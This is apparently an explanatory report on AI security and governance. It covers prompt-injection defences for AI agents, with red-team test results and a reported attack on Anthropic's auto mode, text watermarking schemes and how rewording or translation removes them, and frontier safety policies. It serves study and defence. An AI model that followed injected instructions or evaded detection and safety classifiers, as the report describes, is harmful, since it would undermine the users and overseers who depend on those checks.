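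Microsoft built something closer to the full redesign. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, studied how to give agents security guarantees by tracking the data they use. Labels record whether each piece of data is trustworthy and who may see it. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One message, from Priya, contains confidential sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. A reply that draws on both messages may go only to people who could read both:

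{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without permission. If Priya had copied Marco into the original message, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply without asking. Labels can thus prevent leaks and also save the user from having to approve harmless actions.

In May 2026 Microsoft released this system, FIDES, as part of a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental, and developers have to turn it on. By default, it then hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one, as in the Dual LLM pattern. FIDES adds a check to every tool call and sometimes the cost of a second model. It can be too restrictive, since reading one untrusted item normally makes the rest of the session untrusted. It can also be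 too permissive, because it treats unlabelled tools as trusted. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has similar protection, which is also experimental and covers only some tools.

From July 2026, Microsoft turned on an email filter for prompt injection by default for business customers with certain security plans, according to a Microsoft notice (2026). These customers did not have to do anything to get the filter, whereas developers who want to use FIDES have to label their data and set rules for their tools.

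### What OpenAI and Anthropic released

OpenAI relies mainly on training and on limits to what can leave the system. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company reported that most attacks it knew of failed because safety training led the model to refuse. It was less confident in filters on incoming text, because the most developed attacks resemble ordinary deception and usually get past them. For cases where an attack does persuade the agent, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The check then either blocks the transfer or asks the user.

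In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a stricter, optional setting for people at higher risk that limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it because its limits did not depend on an AI system's judgement, but he inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings did not robustly protect against a determined attacker. According to Willison, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the mode was "not meant for everyone" and meant losing some functionality.

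Anthropic's results are the best evidence that a company might not need to redesign its system. In November 2025 it still described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent. Auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a scan of incoming material for malicious instructions and a classifier that checks actions before the agent takes them.

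Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Willison had predicted this fatigue in 2023. The finding is also a problem for CaMeL and the Rule of Two, since both rely on human approval when an agent needs to do something their rules do not allow.

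Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without it, 0.09 per cent of attempts on these models succeeded, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an automatic review step reduced the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, although OpenAI updated that step shortly before Anthropic published the results.

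Attacks could still succeed even though none did in these tests. If we treat the 72 scenarios as independent and ignore the repetitions, a true success rate of about 4 per cent would produce no successes one time in 20, because 0.96^72 is about 0.05. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, while a real attacker could target the current one. Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80 per cent of the time, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

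### Why the cheaper parts spread further

By late 2026, shipped agents commonly used training, filters and specific limits on outgoing data, but strict separation between planning and untrusted text was uncommon. Google adapted this separation into a check on an existing agent, and Microsoft offered it to developers willing to do the extra work.

The companies mainly argue that strict separation would prevent agents from doing what customers want. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, summarised the available defences in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It described CaMeL's guarantees, the lethal trifecta and Meta's rule, but warned that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable. It suggested combining fixed rules with filters, because rules alone may not give the right balance between security and usefulness.

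This argument suits companies that sell general-purpose agents, but security researchers have made much the same point. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes several ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. In a passage reproduced on the website Conffab, the researchers explain that their patterns deliberately limit what an agent can do. They also thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. The trade-off is therefore real, though the companies have published little evidence on how many everyday tasks strict separation would block. The loss may be small for a narrow agent, such as one that sorts invoices.

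An idea's compatibility with existing systems explains this pattern better than the credibility of the person who proposed it. Google, Meta and Microsoft all refer to Willison's ideas in their own designs, so they evidently took an independent developer seriously. The redesign was technically awkward because it affected every tool, and commercially awkward because general-purpose agents are sold on their ability to act on whatever they find.

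Limits on outgoing data were easier to adopt one at a time. Outside researchers repeatedly reported ways to steal data from AI products, and companies usually responded by blocking only the reported route, as Willison observed in 2025. In July 2026, for example, he described how Anthropic had tightened its rules on which links Claude could open, after an outsider demonstrated a gap in them. Such a fix is small, and the company can see what problem it solves. Rebuilding the agent might have prevented many of these leaks at once, but companies could fix each reported leak without doing so.

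Redesigning a system may take less work if toolmakers label their own data. GitHub has worked with Microsoft to add optional labels to the data it supplies to agents, marking material from public repositories as untrusted and from private ones as confidential. Microsoft hopes to agree a shared format with the developers of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Agent developers would then have less labelling to do, but they would still have to decide which useful actions their agents should refuse.

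## Text watermarking, adopted by Google and held back by OpenAI

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in an AI model's choice of words that someone with the right key can detect. It could help people recognise machine-written essays, fake reviews and propaganda. Watermarking needs far less engineering than redesigning an agent, because it changes only the step that picks the next word. Yet OpenAI had a working method for about three years before it marked any of ChatGPT's text, while Google put a similar method into its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI started marking text in October 2026, after a European law began to require it.

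### Counting green words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published in January 2023 by Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, describes a way to bias this draw. The software uses a secret rule and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token. The lists change at each step, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout.

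The bonus matters most when more than one word is plausible. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, a δ of 2 multiplies the odds of the green one by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent. If the only sensible word is red and starts with a probability of 99.9 per cent, its probability stays above 99 per cent. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that a simpler version of the scheme, which bans red words altogether, can spoil sentences with only one correct continuation.

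To check a passage, a detector recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Ordinary text should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z measures how far the passage is from what chance would produce. For 140 green tokens out of 200, with γ = 0.5,

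z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

A score this high would occur by chance in roughly one passage in 100 million. A 50-token passage that is also 70 per cent green has a z of 2.8, which would occur by chance a few times in every thousand. A larger bonus makes short passages easier to detect, but it also pushes the model towards words it would otherwise be unlikely to produce.

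### Scott Aaronson's scheme at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, developed another watermarking scheme while on leave at OpenAI and described it publicly in November 2022. His scheme would leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace only the source of randomness. The software would use a secret key to pick each token pseudorandomly, according to *Watermarking text in LLM outputs*.

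For each possible next token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then chooses the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.8. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57, so the software writes "grey". Over many different contexts, it would still choose "overcast" 60 per cent of the time. A detector with the key recalculates r for every token in a passage and checks whether the values are unusually high.

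Aaronson was an academic, but his leave gave him direct access to the company that could use the idea. The obstacle came when OpenAI had to decide whether to release the text watermark it had built.

### Why OpenAI held it back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated its text watermarking project for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about one. A person familiar with the project told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button," according to an extract in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

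Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, singled out two surveys that OpenAI conducted in April 2023 as the key to the decision. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69 per cent of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. People often exaggerate how readily they would change their habits, so the 30 per cent figure is a poor forecast of lost business, though it is better evidence that OpenAI's managers had reason to fear such a loss.

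BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been* quotes the other reasons OpenAI gave in public. The company considered its method highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but said that people could remove the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. The last method works because the watermark's pattern depends on the preceding tokens, and deleting the characters changes those tokens. OpenAI also worried that watermarking could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

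OpenAI had reason to be cautious about detection. In January 2023 it released a classifier that tried to recognise AI text from its style, then withdrew it later that year. According to Digital Trends, it caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. The watermark was much more accurate. Search Engine Journal reported that internal documents described it as "99.9% effective", given a long enough passage. The technical objections to watermarking were real, but they applied equally to Google, which adopted it anyway.

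### Google's test on Gemini users

Sumanth Dathathri, Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024. Their software draws several candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it scores every candidate using a secret key and the preceding tokens, and the higher score wins each match. Likely words win more often than absurd ones because they enter the tournament more often. A detector with the key checks whether the words in a text have unusually high scores.

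SynthID-Text has a mode that preserves the quality of the text and another that slightly reduces it for a stronger watermark, according to Nature Asia. To test the quality-preserving mode, Google used a watermarked model for part of Gemini's traffic and an unmarked one for comparison. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses showed no statistically significant difference between the two. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. The method also needed very little extra computing.

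The experiment showed that a company could watermark a busy commercial chatbot without making its answers noticeably worse. It did not test OpenAI's main fear, because Gemini's users rated answers rather than choosing between a service with a watermark and one without. OpenAI surveyed people about how they would react if they knew about the watermark. Users may well see no difference in the answers and still prefer a service that cannot reveal their use of AI.

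### Who pays and who benefits

A company that watermarks its text pays for the engineering and may lose customers, while teachers, publishers and readers get much of the benefit. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a barrier to adoption. It was probably a bigger problem for OpenAI than for Google. ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product, and many students used it for assignments they were supposed to write themselves. Google earned most of its money from advertising, and it had its own reason to want AI-generated content recognisable, because it ran a search engine and a video site.

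*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that companies that add watermarks first risk losing users to competitors with unmarked text. The ChatGPT users in OpenAI's survey were responding to this situation. They would have much less reason to switch if every major chatbot marked its text, so a watermark that was too risky for one company might be acceptable if all of them adopted one.

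Google also made its watermark less threatening to customers by introducing it without a public tool for checking essays, whereas the debate at OpenAI concerned a detector that could catch students. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) proposes using watermarks to measure how much AI-generated content is circulating rather than to identify individual users, partly because people would then have less reason to resist watermarking. But such a system would be of little use to a teacher who wants to check a particular essay.

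This explanation is partly inference, since Google's internal discussions have not become public as OpenAI's did. It explains the two companies' choices better than a difference in technology would, because both had methods that worked.

### The European and Californian rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover systems that only help with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

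The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date for new systems but gave those already on the market until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how companies can meet their legal duty to mark AI-generated output. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. Unlike the early Responsible Care programme in the chemical industry, the code is backed by a legal duty, so a company that refuses to sign must still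 mark its output.

California's AI Transparency Act, which state legislators had postponed from January, took effect in the same week as the European duty, as Barnes & Thornburg noted. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free public tool for detecting them. It does not cover text, so the legal pressure for text watermarks came from Europe.

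### What the developers did in 2026

Google already had SynthID-Text in Gemini and had released a version for others to use. It signed the European code in July, but did not have to introduce text watermarking to meet a deadline.

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models launched on or after 2 August. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) traces this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal and states that the company introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Anthropic also marks text Claude has only proofread, which the Act does not require. Anthropic responds that a few corrections may leave too little of a pattern to detect.

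In August, OpenAI's marking still focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). On 5 October the company announced its own text watermark, textGrain, which OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents as a response to the AI Act. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would mark eligible text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, but businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for some of them. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

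Meta has signed the code, but the measures InfoQ (2026) described in August concerned its images and other media. Meta also releases models that people can run on their own computers, where a text watermark is much harder to enforce.

OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU, which is strong evidence that regulation changed its behaviour. The law may have worked partly through competition, because it required OpenAI's rivals to mark their text too. But Anthropic also marks text outside the EU, and Google watermarked Gemini before the law required it, so competition alone has not been enough to make OpenAI mark text everywhere. OpenAI describes its regional launch as a chance to learn from use and feedback.

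Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2 December 2026). Anthropic had promised in August to offer a detection service soon.

### How easily people can remove a watermark

The green-list scheme shows why editing weakens a watermark. Suppose someone randomly replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens in the earlier example. A token still counts as evidence only if it and the token before it both survive, which has a probability of 0.75², or about 56 per cent. The other tokens will be green about half the time. The expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to about 122, and z falls from 5.7 to about 3.2.

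If each list depends on the four preceding tokens, all five tokens must survive, which has a probability of only 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The expected z is then about 1.3, too low to distinguish the passage from ordinary writing. Designers may still prefer longer contexts because they make it harder for outsiders to work out the secret rule and forge the watermark.

OpenAI's results for textGrain show a similar weakness. With a target of one false alarm per 100 unmarked passages, its detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 per cent. Detection was also substantially lower for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

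Supporters reply that a watermark can be useful even if determined people can remove it, because many people paste AI text unchanged and removal takes some effort. Anthropic also argues that if someone has replaced every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. This reply is more convincing for careless cheating than for organised propaganda, since anyone producing thousands of messages can automate the rewording.

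Watermarking is also hard to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The usual watermark is part of the software that picks tokens, so anyone running the model can switch it off. Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark through their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, but further training can weaken it. Even if every company watermarked the text from its own services, people could reword it with an unmarked open model.

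### The risk of false accusations

A low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short essays, 100 of them written by a watermarked model. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would catch 80 of them and accuse 9 honest students, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If the cheating students changed enough words to reduce detection to 17 per cent, the detector would catch only 17 essays and still accuse 9 honest students, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

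A stricter threshold reduces this risk. In the green-list example, a threshold of z = 4 would flag roughly one in 30,000 ordinary passages and still catch the unedited passage, which scored 5.7. It would miss the same passage after editing, even with the shorter context. A school that mainly wants to avoid accusing honest students might accept missing some edited text.

Watermark detection doesn't depend on how fluent the writing sounds, so a detector has no particular reason to flag a non-native speaker's own prose as AI output. OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers was mainly that people would look down on them for using AI as an aid. A detector cannot solve that problem, because it cannot show whether a student asked AI to write an essay or to help with its English. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

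Withholding a watermark no longer protects users much from detection. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors that work from the text alone, without a watermark key. One, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on their samples and largely kept its accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words. ChatGPT users who worried about exposure in 2023 could therefore be detected by 2025 without OpenAI's help. This weakens the commercial case against watermarks but also reduces how much a watermark adds to detection.

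### Checking that a watermark is there

Outsiders have trouble confirming that a company has applied the watermark it announced. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He used a published test in which a model repeatedly chooses between several words after different pieces of text. A watermark's hidden rule should make the model's preferences shift with the preceding text. In ten initial versions of the test, he found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable, although Anthropic had stated that it marked the model's text.

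Further experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. If the software treats text in the user's prompt as already seen, it may leave out the watermark at the point the test examines. Desyatirikov redesigned the test and found a large shift in Fable but little in two older Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. Anthropic later listed both as watermarked, and one then showed a shift the same size as Fable's.

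This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's watermark was active, but Desyatirikov called the planned test inconclusive. Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests, and an open model without a watermark could produce as large a shift. An auditor with the key could settle the question much more easily.

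## Frontier safety policies, from a nonprofit's proposal to law

Companies wrote their own frontier safety policies before legislators made parts of them compulsory, whereas OpenAI did not watermark ChatGPT's text until a law required it. The policies also require more of a company than watermarking does, because in their original form they could stop it from training or releasing its next model. A nonprofit proposed the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a policy by the end of 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to halt.

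### METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy

METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed these policies when it was still called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano, whose earlier essays had given RLHF its safety purpose, with much of the thinking. METR wanted each developer to state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle with the developer's existing protections. A good policy would cover these limits, the protections, tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes a limit, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments.

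METR designed the idea to appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought such fears premature. Development would stop if tests found a dangerous ability and would otherwise continue. METR also hoped that companies would work out practical details that regulators could later use. Some readers worried that companies would offer these policies as a substitute for regulation, and within a month METR had edited its proposal to rule this out.

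Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's public explanation. The idea's move from outside researchers to the company is unusually well documented. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and, in its announcement, recognised the group's leadership in originating the approach. Governments were also interested by then. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and wrote that it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one.

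### How a policy can halt development

Suppose a developer worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A policy like the one METR proposed would work in four steps.

1. The company sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's was the ability to give significant help with such a weapon to people who have only a basic scientific education.
2. It tests new models for that ability, with advice from biologists. One kind of test compares novices who can use the model with novices who cannot.
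3. It decides which safeguards a model past the threshold needs. Restrictions and monitoring must stop users from getting this help, and security must be strong enough to prevent theft of the model.
4. It halts if the safeguards are not ready. Without reliable restrictions, it does not deploy the model, even to its own staff. Without adequate security, it protects the existing model as well as it can and develops no more models with the same ability.

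The fourth step covers training as well as release because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers. Thieves who copied the model could remove its restrictions and keep using it even if the company switched off its own service.

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered its models at the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic planned to define Level 4 later. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not make stronger models safe as fast as it could build them. It also said it would not accept a catastrophic risk from its own models because other companies' models posed the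 same risk.

A test gives useful warning only if it comes before the model crosses the threshold. The first policy therefore called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and the threshold, enough to cover a successor trained at four times the scale but not at eight. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, and it dropped the fixed figure because nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence.

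### The Seoul deadline

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit. Four more companies signed later. The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025.

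| Company | First published |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Naver | Mid-2024 |
| Magic | Mid-2024 |
| Meta | February 2025 |
| G42 | February 2025 |
| Cohere | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 |
| Amazon | February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 |

Five companies published policies in the first 16 months or so, seven published around the time of the Paris summit, and METR's count had not grown by the end of the year. This timing fits a shared deadline much better than it fits imitation, which produces a gradual build-up in the Bass model.

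Imitation probably mattered more at the start. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies before any company had signed the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic credits its own example for prompting them. But all three companies were also talking to governments that wanted such policies, so the early dates don't show how much was due to copying and how much to political pressure. Companies may also have felt peer pressure at the summit, since each signed alongside its rivals.

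The deadline carried no penalty, and eight of the twenty signatories missed it or met it only loosely. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. By June 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no public framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed the commitments.

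### Which parts other companies copied

METR also recorded which elements each of the twelve policies contained.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| A plan to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection against model theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
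| A schedule for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The elements that every company adopted fitted its existing business. Companies already restricted what their models would do for customers, and promising to update a policy requires almost nothing of them. Fewer were willing to say when they would stop. Amazon, for example, described when it would hold back a release but not when it would stop developing a model. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had the whole mechanism of thresholds, tests, safeguards and conditions for halting both release and development.

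METR's table records whether an element appears, so a firm promise and a vague one count equally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI looked at the wording more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

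Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The policies often left unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers judged only documents, so the scores did not account for good unwritten practices or for companies ignoring their own policies.

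Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing version of every practice would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies had therefore copied the general form of a safety policy without copying many of their rivals' strongest commitments. The hospitals that adopted quality management late also took over a standard form, but they copied it closely.

### How the policies became law

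METR had hoped that regulators would build on voluntary policies, and they did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for new rules in the European Union, California and New York. All three jurisdictions expect developers to write down how they will manage catastrophic risk.

| Rule | What a developer must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
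| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register, publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

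The European code, which is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Signatories must define risk levels by what a model can do, and at least one level must be beyond the current model's abilities. This keeps METR's idea of setting thresholds before a model reaches them. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, so a company with no public policy, such as Mistral, may still have written one for regulators. The AI Act scheduled the underlying duties to begin in August 2025 and the European Commission's powers to enforce them a year later.

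SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which must also cover models that only its own staff use. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, the first legal penalty of this kind in the United States. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause, for example, can keep that promise without pausing.

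The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The act defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The public will not be able to obtain incident reports filed under the act through the state's public records law.

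New York opened registration on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

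These laws required companies to have a policy but let them decide most of its content. That may discourage precise promises, since a company is less likely to be fined if its rules are vague. Waldman found a related problem with vague rules in privacy law. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a commitment in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily legally binding.

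### Two years of changes at Anthropic

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between 2023 and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when the company updated its policy page in December (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels and promises to halt if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between full tests instead of three, and widens an exception for reckless competitors |
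| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that level 3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the promise to halt; adds public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, request outside review of risk reports |
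| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research and limits who must see unredacted risk reports |

The early versions did affect what Anthropic built. To meet its level 3 standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. The policy had made them a condition of release, so this is good evidence that the company adopted the policy in practice. But that same month, version 2.2 made the security part of the standard easier to meet. Anthropic argued that theft by insiders mattered little to the risks that level 3 addressed.

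In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) also reported where it had fallen short. One set of tests finished three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such details, but Anthropic was reviewing itself, and one of its remedies was to allow more time between tests.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to halt

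Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0, which replaced most of the policy that day, removed that language.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change by comparing its original hopes with what had happened. It considered the policy successful in several ways. The policy had pushed Anthropic's staff to build stronger safeguards, and the level 3 safeguards had proved affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and governments had started to require them.

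Anthropic's main disappointment was that thresholds had not produced agreement about danger. It had expected that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

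Research by AI systems raised a similar difficulty. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a detailed safety case for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy had not required one.

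The remaining threshold is also hard to apply. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold concerns the overall pace, so if AI tools greatly sped up research while a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, the model would not have crossed it.

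Anthropic was also disappointed that governments had moved slowly and that American politics had turned towards economic growth and competition. Another disappointment was that no single company could provide some of the safeguards that stronger models might need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

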